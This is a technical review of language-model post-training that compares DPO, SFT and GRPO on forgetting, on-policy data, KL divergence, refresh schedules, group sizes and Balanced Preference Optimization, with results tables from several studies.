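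Other developers rely less on DPO. NVIDIA's recent Nemotron reports describe RLHF with generative judges, although Lambert lists Nemotron 3 as having used DPO, combined with a second loss in one offline stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, usually applies reinforcement learning directly to an instruction-tuned model, on the grounds that preference tuning shapes taste well but correctness poorly. Many instruction-tuned models have already been through preference training, though, so this approach does not necessarily avoid it.

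Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories can afford methods that can produce better models. He attributes part of the gap to DPO's fixed dataset, which limits what the model can learn. Liquid AI's LFM2 has a length-normalized DPO stage that combines existing answers with newly generated ones.

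## Training on the model's own answers

DPO's fixed dataset may also affect how much a model forgets. As training changes the model, the stored answers become less like the ones it would write. Since 2025, several research groups have argued that training on newly generated answers, as PPO and GRPO do, protects earlier knowledge. If they are right, the extra computation used to generate answers improves retention as well as performance.

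### What makes data on-policy

Data are on-policy if the model being trained sampled them with its current weights, and off-policy if they come from people, another model or an older copy of the same model. The distinction is a matter of degree, since pairs sampled from the starting model are on-policy at the first step of DPO and become less so with every update.

The effect of on-policy data is easy to confuse with the effects of negative examples and a KL penalty. Negative examples are answers that training makes less probable. Methods combine the three features in different ways. GRPO uses on-policy data and negative examples, with or without a KL penalty. DPO uses negative examples but usually off-policy data. SFT normally uses none of the three, though a developer can make it on-policy by training on correct answers the model has just written.

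### The argument from divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the best-known argument that on-policy data limit forgetting:

- The further a model moves from its starting point on the new task, measured by KL divergence, the more it forgets on other tasks.
- On-policy training reaches the same performance on the new task with less divergence.
- So on-policy training forgets less for the same gain.

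The conclusion was tested on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct by training dozens of models with SFT or GRPO on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty and rewarded only correctness. The SFT runs used mathematics answers from DeepSeek R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o. Forgetting was measured as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a programming test.

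As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed under GRPO but fell under SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. The comparison covers many learning rates and batch sizes, so one badly tuned SFT run can't explain the gap. SFT on the chemistry task produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

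### Does divergence predict forgetting?

Testing the link between divergence and forgetting required far more training runs than was practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many ways to get a perfect score. They then trained the network only on the digits, and its accuracy on clothing fell.

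The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, measured on the digits alone, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. Total variation, another distance between output distributions, had an $R^2$ of 0.80. The $R^2$ values were 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activations and 0.34 to 0.58 for changes in its weights.

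For the language models, the same kind of fit gave an $R^2$ of 0.71, which is still a strong relationship. Another group, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), found a weaker one in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a number puzzle. They compared GRPO with SFT on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and with "Self-SFT", which uses correct answers the starting model wrote before training. The table gives the divergence and the average loss on other tasks, in points, for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

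| Trained on | Self-SFT: KL, loss | SFT: KL, loss | GRPO: KL, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| MMLU | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest divergence and the smallest loss on every task, as the argument predicts. But on MMLU and Countdown, the kind of SFT with the lower divergence forgot more. Divergence is an even worse guide across tasks. GRPO lost 0.9 points on one task at a divergence of 34.9, while Self-SFT lost 14 points on another at a divergence of 3. Over all the models, methods and tasks for which Chen and colleagues measured both, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an $R^2$ of only 0.27. They estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of the scatter is noise. Even so, KL on the new task looks useful as a rough guide for comparing very different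 methods on one task, but too imprecise to predict how much a model will forget.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on how much performance on an old task can change:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ the average divergence per token on prompts from the old task. The bound is loose: with rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, it still allows a change of 22 points. More importantly, it depends on divergence on the old task, while Shenfeld and colleagues measure divergence on the new one. Their measure can substitute for divergence on the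 old task only if the two tasks are similar enough.

### Why on-policy training might stay closer

Suppose the starting model gives a prompt's correct answer A a probability of 30%, correct answer B 10%, and correct answer C one in a million, with the rest going to wrong answers. A trained model can get a perfect score in many ways, at very different distances from the start:

| Trained model | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ |
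|---|---|
| A 75%, B 25% | 0.92 |
| Only A | 1.20 |
| Only B | 2.30 |
| Only C | 13.8 |

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so in practice it would never find C. SFT on another model's answers may well teach C, because a stronger model can phrase its solutions in ways the starting model almost never would.

Shenfeld and colleagues state this as a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Keeping only the correct samples gives the distribution in the first row, which is the closest to the starting model among all distributions that are always correct. A policy-gradient step then moves the model towards that distribution. Under certain conditions, repeating these two steps converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$.

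The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible answers, that the policies form an exponential family that includes an always-correct one, and that the fits are either exact or have errors that add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. Two of the assumptions also conflict if read literally. The family in the proof gives every answer some probability, so none of its policies is always correct, and the theorem describes a limit at best.

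Exact fitting is also unrealistic. When training adjusts the answers' scores directly, a gradient step raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. A's score therefore rises faster than B's, and the model drifts from the first row of the table towards the second. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell substantially during online training on mathematics, a narrowing that fits this pattern.

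The narrowing matters because the theorem and the experiments use opposite directions of KL. The theorem concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, an average over the trained model's answers, while the best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, an average over the starting model's answers. As B's probability approaches zero, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ stays below 1.20 while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ grows without limit. In the toy experiment the two predicted forgetting almost equally well (0.93 and 0.96), so the mismatch mattered little there.

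### Fresh answers or negative examples?

GRPO differs from SFT in using both answers sampled from the current model and negative examples, so either could explain why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two factors on the chemistry task by adding two methods. "1–0 Reinforce" samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. Their version of SimPO uses the SFT answers as chosen and wrong answers from an outside model as rejected.

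| Method | On-policy data | Negative examples | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Little |
| SFT | No | No | Much |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Much |

In retaining old knowledge, 1–0 Reinforce resembled GRPO even though it uses no negative examples, while SimPO, which does use them, resembled SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also produced much smaller KL shifts for the same accuracy. These results count against the claim by Lai and colleagues (2025) that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from negative examples.

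The SimPO row is the most interesting for preference training because it suggests that a contrast between good and bad answers does not by itself protect against forgetting. But the result covers only one task and one small model, and both answers in each pair came from outside the model. The comparison did not test DPO or pairs written by an earlier version of the model, which many developers use together. Such pairs are a much milder departure from the model's own answers, and DPO has a reference model, which SimPO lacks.

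Chen and colleagues provide broader evidence on negative examples. They ran REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with a reward of 0 for wrong answers and no baseline, so wrong answers contribute nothing to the reward term, as in 1–0 Reinforce. Each cell gives the gain on the target task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in points; a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
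|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

REINFORCE's low forgetting is a little less impressive because it often learned less, but on Countdown with Qwen it gained more than SFT and lost nothing. The KL penalty doesn't explain the low forgetting either, since GRPO had much the same gains and losses without it, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

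Some of the SFT losses are too large to be explained by lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to 0%. A model that retained most of its knowledge should still win sometimes, so Llama had probably begun to treat every prompt as a number puzzle. Shenfeld and colleagues recognized the same problem and compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. SFT therefore changed the representations more than GRPO did, but this doesn't show how many facts were unrecoverable.

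### Good off-policy data can do better

Off-policy training, on labels fixed in advance, can also keep a model close to its starting point. In the toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each picture, the always-correct distribution of labels that diverged least from the starting network. This distribution takes the network's own probabilities for the correct labels and scales them up to total 100%. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" forgot less than reinforcement learning did and had the best trade-off of any method they tried. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off.

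A language-model developer can easily draw from such an oracle by sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers. Training on the remaining answers, called Self-SFT, caused the model to forget badly. It lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's MMLU score by 14 points, slightly more than SFT on another model's answers did.

The likely reason is that the dataset held at most five of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt, and the model trained on them twice. SFT keeps making those particular answers more probable long after the model can solve the task. On-policy training stops changing the model once all its answers are correct, because the expected gradient of the reward is then zero. The toy experiment had only ten labels, so a network could match the oracle's proportions instead of memorizing a few samples.

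Self-SFT works better when the answers come from a more recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each training pass, and this "Iterative-SFT" matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Training on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked, with slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. One GRPO run could therefore supply data for several training runs that use less compute.

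### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues instead explain the advantage of on-policy data by the model's distance to the ideal policy, $\pi^*$, rather than its distance from the starting model. SFT minimizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the ideal policy's answers and heavily penalizes a model that gives any of them a low probability. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over the model's own answers and penalizes those to which the ideal policy gives a low probability.

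SFT is usually expected to forget less than reinforcement learning, because its forward KL objective spreads probability over everything in the target, while the reverse KL objective of reinforcement learning tends to settle on one part. A simulation showed when this reasoning fails, using a target with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. The reasoning held when the model was a single curve over the old knowledge. By the time overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, overlap with the old knowledge had dropped by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement learning.

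When the model had two curves, the ranking changed, and reverse KL preserved the old curve better. It moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Forward KL first stretched the spare curve and took probability from the old one to cover the gap, which reduced overlap by 0.12. Chen and colleagues think the two-curve case is more realistic because a real model has many separate skills.

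A language model has no spare component for each new task, so the simulation offers only an intuition. It still yields the useful prediction that reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, as it did when Chen and colleagues placed the new task further from where the spare curve began.

### When on-policy training still forgets

Harmon and colleagues found similar amounts of forgetting from SFT and reinforcement learning in released models. Those models differ in their starting points, data and length of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of on-policy data. It does show that the large gap seen in controlled experiments doesn't always appear between released models.

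Luo and colleagues argue that the controlled experiments used tasks too familiar to the models. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images as well as text, on five recent tasks in a row, including medical pictures, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured just after training on each task, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On eleven outside benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the SFT model 44.9%. The GRPO model therefore forgot less than the SFT model, as *RL's Razor* would predict, but still forgot a lot. Adding a KL penalty on the current task's prompts raised GRPO's final accuracy to 52.2%, though the penalty did not consistently help at other model sizes.

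Training on a single new task can damage a model's existing skills. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on one task at a time. In the worst case, GRPO on medical pictures cut the 2-billion-parameter model's score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects, by 67% of its original value. The average over ten benchmarks stayed nearly flat in such runs because scores in science and mathematics rose. The damaged models still wrote fluent reasoning, but it no longer matched the picture. They described objects that weren't there, took shortcuts or stopped checking their work.

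The model in that worst case scored 99.8% on the medical questions. A score that high from such a small model suggests that it found a shortcut in the data, which may have made the damage unusually severe. But other runs also had large losses, including 40.5% on the navigation task. With a KL penalty, the worst loss was still 36%. SFT was even worse, with a loss of 78.8% on the medical task.

Kumar and colleagues propose checking the model on inputs unrelated to the task. Before training, they run it once on 1,280 sequences of random tokens and store a summary of its predictions. During training they add a penalty for changing them, based on

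$$\Big\lVert \sum_v \big(\pi_\theta(v \mid c) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c)\big)\,\phi(v) \Big\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the beginning of a random sequence and $\phi(v)$ is the vector with which the model represents token $v$. Replacing a token with a near-synonym costs little, because the two have similar vectors. With this penalty, the worst loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1% in all nine combinations of task and model size. It added about 11% to the time per step, compared with 37% for the ordinary KL penalty.

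Random tokens work, surprisingly, because they only need to reveal that the model's behaviour has changed, and a change that damages counting apparently shows up on nonsense too. With enough sequences, random tokens protected the model about as well as real examples or better. According to Kumar and colleagues' analysis, however, random tokens can't protect abilities close to the new task, because the penalty needs relevant content for those.

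Both studies used models that process images. Kumar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting in four text-only models, so the alarming figures probably don't carry over directly to ordinary chatbots. But Lanchantin and colleagues found a clear loss in a text-only chatbot during preference training. They ran online DPO on Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, using real users' prompts and a reward model to choose the better answers. The model's score on MATH500, a mathematics test, fell from 47.4 to 35.0. When they mixed mathematics problems into the same training, the score rose to 57.3. On-policy data therefore did not prevent the loss from training on chat prompts alone. It may have reduced the loss, but they did not report the mathematics score after offline DPO on those prompts for comparison.

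### Refreshing the answers less often

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how fresh the answers need to be by varying the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates them. DPO is fully online if that model is refreshed after every update, ordinary offline DPO if it is never refreshed, and semi-online anywhere in between. The two columns come from separate training, one on mathematics and one on chat, and the AlpacaEval column gives win rates with GPT-4o as judge.

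| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not run | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Semi-online DPO performed about as well as the fully online methods, while offline DPO did much worse, especially on chat. The training data therefore mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. These results cover learning the new task, but no run measured forgetting at different refresh intervals. The argument that semi-online DPO also protects knowledge therefore relies mainly on Iterative-SFT, which refreshed its answers once per pass.

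Semi-online training saves time because many machines can generate answers in parallel between refreshes without waiting for new weights. Lanchantin and colleagues did not report how much time this saved. The number of answers stays the same, since one pass over 10,000 prompts needs as many whether the model writes them all at the start or a few at each step. A developer who wants to generate fewer answers has to reuse them over several passes or training runs, and they become staler as the model changes.

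*Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to design proteins, partly because generation and scoring can then run as separate large batches. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* argues that methods like GRPO can also work with older answers if developers limit the size of updates and control which data the model trains on.

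Replacing the reference model during training could undo the benefit for retention. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues replaced it at each refresh with the latest version of the model being trained. Without this, answers in the mathematics runs tended to collapse to very short ones. But the updated reference only discourages large changes since the last refresh, so a series of small changes can still take the model far from where it began.

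Fresh answers may reduce the need for a retention term. Adding one didn't help in the mathematics runs, which the researchers attributed to the chosen answers losing little probability even without it. But chosen answers can still lose probability when they are very similar to the rejected ones, even if the model wrote both, as Razin and colleagues' safety experiment showed.

People can't easily label answers fast enough for any of these schedules. A developer with 100,000 human comparisons can run offline DPO immediately, but a reward model, a judge model or a program has to score fresh answers. The comparison of update intervals doesn't count the resources this scoring takes.

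### Fewer answers per prompt

Generating fewer answers for each prompt also saves compute. GRPO runs often use 8 or 16, and Shenfeld and colleagues used 64. Wu, Ma and colleagues argue in *It Takes Two* (2025) that two can be enough. If one answer is right and the other wrong, GRPO's normalization gives them weights of +1 and −1, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely, much as DPO does. A larger group reduces noise in the gradient estimate but does not change its average value.

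The drawback is that two answers often agree, and then neither gets any weight. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both a success and a failure with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.5$, the chance that a group of answers is useful is 50% with two answers and almost 100% with 16. For $p = 0.1$, it is 18% with two and 81% with 16. A fair comparison uses the same total number of answers, such as 16 answers to one prompt and two answers to each of eight prompts. At $p = 0.1$, the chance that at least one of the eight pairs is useful is 80%, almost the same as for the group of 16. Small groups therefore waste less than they seem to, provided the developer has plenty of prompts.

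If generation takes 60% of training time, going from 16 answers to two cuts generation to an eighth and makes training about 2.1 times faster. Roitman estimates a speedup of about four times from the same 60% figure, but even removing generation entirely would give only 2.5. A larger gain requires the weight updates to take less time as well, which is possible because there are fewer answers to train on.

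Other results suggest that very small groups reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Search-E1* (2026), going from five answers to three reduced total time by 28% and the average score by 0.9 points. *MC-GRPO* (2026) points to noise in the group average as a cause. If the model typically scores 0.5 and its two answers score 0.7 and 0.9, GRPO makes the first less likely even though it is better than usual. With two answers per prompt, comparing answers with the median of a slightly larger sample raised accuracy by up to 4.6 points, which suggests that plain GRPO loses accuracy at that size. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from more than eight answers per prompt.

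Generating the same number of answers for every prompt is probably not the best choice. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates that eight answers can be more than an easy prompt needs but too few to produce a single success on a hard one. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) adapts the number to the prompt. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, this reached 34.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% when cutting the number equally for all prompts. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) generates many answers but trains on a varied subset, and reached 99% of GRPO's best score 1.7 to 3 times faster.

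These studies report time and accuracy on the trained task but don't report forgetting. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose GRPO runs used only five answers per prompt and lost almost no performance on most tasks. It is unknown whether two answers would protect old knowledge equally well. The noisier gradients from fewer answers could move the weights in directions that don't help the new task, and some of those changes might damage other abilities.

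## More prompts or more answers per prompt

A developer who generates fewer answers per prompt can use more prompts with the same resources. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024) instead argue in *BPO* for fewer prompts and more answers per prompt. They describe the benefit in terms of knowledge, but their aim is to add knowledge through preference training rather than to retain existing knowledge.

### Knowledge breadth and depth

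Wang and colleagues define knowledge breadth as how comprehensive a model or a source of knowledge is, and knowledge depth as how deep that knowledge goes. A dataset with one question each about tides, tax law and Bach has more breadth than one with three questions about tides. A dataset gains depth if it has several answers to the same question about tides, such as one that mentions the Moon's pull, another that adds the Sun's, and a third that explains why some coasts have only one high tide a day.

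Their argument runs as follows:

- New prompts bring in new subjects, so prompts supply breadth.
- Different answers to the same prompt treat it in different detail, so answers supply depth.
- Ordinary preference datasets have tens of thousands of prompts but only two answers to each.
- Training on such data therefore starves the model of depth, and a better balance between prompts and answers should produce a better model.

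The claim about ordinary datasets is true of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's large public collection of human comparisons, and of the data for Llama 2. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's developers used two answers per prompt to cover as many prompts as possible. But InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and UltraFeedback has four. Developers often discard the extra answers before DPO. For its *Tulu 3* family of open models (2024), the Allen Institute for AI collected four answers per prompt, then used the highest-rated as the chosen answer and a random lower-rated one as the rejected answer.

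It is less clear that more answers add depth. If the model being trained writes all the answers, they contain little it could not already produce, and comparing them mainly makes it favour the better ones. If a stronger model writes them, they can add new facts, but one detailed answer per prompt could do the same. The number of answers is therefore a poor measure of depth in the ordinary sense, since sixteen paraphrases of the same answer add no detail.

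### Balanced Preference Optimization

Wang and colleagues built a method on this argument, Balanced Preference Optimization (BPO). On HH-RLHF it works like this:

1. **Choose prompts.** An embedding turns each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and BPO keeps the most central tenth of the prompts, which leaves 2,744.
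2. **Generate and score answers.** Each prompt gets 16 answers, and GPT-4 scores them. Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs, or 329,280 over all the prompts. BPO keeps the tenth with the largest score gaps, which is 32,928 pairs.
3. **Compute gradients.** For each of these pairs, BPO computes the direction in which training on it would push a set of LoRA matrices. It then projects this very long vector down to a much shorter one.
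4. **Choose pairs.** BPO clusters the short vectors and keeps the pairs nearest each cluster's center. This leaves 3,312 pairs.
5. **Train.** The model goes through ordinary DPO on those pairs.

The projection makes the clustering practical. With 40 million LoRA weights and 2 bytes per number, the full gradients of 32,928 pairs would take up about 2.6 terabytes. Randomly projecting each gradient down to 8,192 numbers reduces this to about half a gigabyte and barely changes the distances between gradients.

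Gradients can reveal redundancy that the text does not. Training on two pairs adds little if they push the weights in almost the same direction, which may happen even when the pairs are on different subjects. Pairs from the same prompt, however, may push the weights in different directions. BPO therefore keeps more pairs for some prompts than for others, which is how it adapts "depth" to each sample.

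Both rounds of clustering favour typical examples over unusual ones. Each cluster keeps some representatives, but a rare subject without its own cluster will probably be lost. BPO may therefore lose more breadth than the word "balanced" suggests.

Wang and colleagues tested BPO on Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B, using HH-RLHF and a safety dataset. They scored the trained models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. The results for Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF were:

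| Method | Training pairs | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27,000 | 4.71 | 18.14% |
| BPO | 3,312 | 5.48 | 40.25% |

BPO more than doubled the AlpacaEval win rate with about an eighth of the pairs. It also did better overall than two baselines that use several pairs per prompt. One, Curry-DPO, trains on the pairs in order, from the most obvious difference in quality to the most subtle. The other, *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), generates 16 answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and keeps every pair whose score gap exceeds a threshold. The number of pairs per prompt can therefore range from none, when the answers are uniformly good, to dozens, when they are very uneven.

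RS-DPO beat BPO on MT-Bench when Llama-2-13B was trained on HH-RLHF. MT-Bench has only 80 tasks, so small differences on it are weak evidence for either method. Still, this exception suggests that RS-DPO's plain threshold on the score gap can sometimes do as well as BPO's gradient clustering.

### Where the gains come from

BPO's improvement over DPO is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to attribute to the number of answers per prompt, because BPO also changes who wrote the answers, who judged them, how far apart they are in quality and which prompts the model trains on.

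The number of pairs per prompt hardly changes in the final training data. The 3,312 pairs average 1.2 for each of the 2,744 prompts, compared with one in the original dataset. Some prompts may keep several pairs while others lose all of theirs, but on average the model trains on only slightly more answers per prompt than it would under plain DPO. Most of the 16 answers serve as candidates from which BPO picks a good pair.

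Picking a good pair can help a lot on its own. Khaki and colleagues compared several ways of building pairs for Llama-2-7B, including "best-vs-worst", which generates 16 answers and trains on only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. It beat DPO trained on the original annotated pairs, even though both used one pair per prompt. It did so even when the reward model had learned only from those same annotations, so better labels from outside don't explain the difference. Khaki and colleagues attribute the gain to the model having written both answers itself. The larger gap in quality between the answers may also have helped.

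RS-DPO did even better than best-vs-worst, which could support using more pairs per prompt. But RS-DPO also had more pairs in total and trained for the same four passes, so it made more updates. The comparison can't separate the effect of more pairs per prompt from the effect of more updates. BPO's advantage over DPO doesn't have this particular problem, since BPO trained on far fewer pairs.

*Tulu 3* also found that new answers can help without increasing the number of answers per prompt. It took the prompts from existing preference datasets, generated and labelled new answers with its own pipeline, and got better models than with the original answers.

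In Wang and colleagues' ablations, a simple version of BPO that balances prompts and answers uniformly, without adapting to each sample, already gave significant improvements. The gradient step therefore doesn't explain all of BPO's gains, although the uniform version still relies on newly generated answers. On the safety data, ordinary generations lowered the scores because the two answers in a pair differed too little. The extra answers did harm until they offered enough contrast, which counts against a simple reading of the depth argument. This result also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO can make chosen answers less likely when the rejected ones closely resemble them.

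Some of the jump from 18% to 40% probably reflects the choice of judge. GPT-4 scored the answers used to build BPO's pairs, and MT-Bench and AlpacaEval normally rely on GPT-4's judgments too, whereas the plain DPO run used human labels. BPO's training data was therefore much closer to what scores well on the benchmarks. Judge models also tend to favour longer answers, so a model that learned to write more could score higher without any gain in knowledge.

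Neither benchmark tests whether a model retained facts. A quarter of the MT-Bench tasks are about science or the humanities, but GPT-4 grades the overall quality of the reply, and nobody compares the facts a model gave before and after training. Researchers could measure depth by counting the correct and relevant facts in answers of equal length, but they would need question-by-question tests like those of Harmon and colleagues to measure retention. BPO's short training run might well cause less forgetting than plain DPO because it makes fewer updates, but we can't tell from the published scores.

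### What the pair count leaves out

Wang and colleagues say that BPO maintains training efficiency. This is true of the DPO stage, which takes about an eighth as long. But BPO keeps only 3,312 pairs from a much larger set, and most of the work goes into the pairs it discards.

Before training starts, a developer has to generate 43,904 answers, or nearly 9 million tokens at 200 tokens per answer. GPT-4 then has to score them all, a dependence that Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. RS-DPO needs as many answers per prompt, but Khaki and colleagues scored them with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, which a developer can run locally.

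The gradients also take a lot of computation. Computing the gradient for a pair accounts for nearly all the computation in a training step, and BPO does it for 32,928 pairs, more than the 27,000 in the whole DPO dataset. The table shows the number of gradient computations, including those for selection, by total number of passes over the training data.

| Passes over the training data | DPO | BPO |
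|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 | 36,240 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 42,864 |
| 12 | 324,000 | 72,672 |

BPO needs about a third more gradient computations than DPO for a single training pass. If DPO updates all the weights, each LoRA gradient takes roughly a third less computation than a training step, so the two methods need about the same amount of computation. BPO saves computation when the developer trains for several passes or reuses the selected pairs in a hyperparameter search. For twelve single-pass runs, BPO would need less than a quarter of DPO's gradient computations, and the generation and scoring would also be done only once.

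That advantage lasts only as long as the selection stays valid. A different starting model has different gradients, so the developer would have to compute them again. If the answers are meant to come from the model in training, the developer would also have to generate new ones.

For someone who already has 27,000 labelled pairs, BPO adds the work of generating and judging answers. It makes more sense for someone with many prompts and no labels, who would have to generate and judge answers anyway. A fair test would then compare BPO with DPO trained on new answers to more prompts, for the same total spending.

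### Dividing a fixed budget

Song and colleagues fixed the number of answers that need a rating at 48,000. They extended HH-RLHF from two answers per prompt to four, adding answers from two models without preference training, and ranked the answers with a reward model. They trained on 24,000 prompts with two answers each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. One method, SFT, trained only on the top answer, and the other used a ranking loss that compares each answer with all the worse ones. The scores come from a second reward model.

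| Model and method | 24,000 × 2 | 16,000 × 3 | 12,000 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, SFT | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| OPT-1.3B, ranking loss | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| LLaMA-7B, SFT | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |
| LLaMA-7B, ranking loss | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |

Fewer prompts with more answers gave better results every time. When Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with an eighth of the data, four answers per prompt also beat two in all the settings, and they report that GPT-4's judgments agreed. This is the best evidence for collecting more answers per prompt rather than more prompts.

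The SFT rows improve from the first column to the last, even though SFT uses only one answer per prompt and so trains on half as many examples. They improve because the best of four answers tends to be better than the best of two. The ranking loss also benefits from more comparisons, since four answers give six pairs. 12,000 prompts with four answers each therefore yield 72,000 comparisons, while 24,000 prompts with two answers each yield 24,000. Both reward models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, which may have raised the scores of answers that the first model rated highly.

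Later studies mostly favour more prompts over more answers per prompt. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to mathematics problems and tested how well they picked the best of several new solutions. A set of 55,000 training solutions could come from 11,000 problems with five solutions each, or from an eighth as many problems with 40 solutions each. For a given amount of data, using more problems consistently worked better. They recommend collecting diverse prompts first and then sampling several answers to each.

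*Tulu 3* reports a similar test with DPO. Adding new prompts improved the model noticeably. Another experiment kept UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts fixed and formed more pairs from the four existing answers to each, up to 383,000 pairs in total. Average performance stayed about the same despite six times as much training data, and scores fell slightly on DROP, GSM8K and AlpacaEval. This experiment added no new answers, and the answers in many of the added pairs must have been close in quality. The result is therefore evidence against training on every possible pair, but it provides little evidence about generating more answers and choosing among them.

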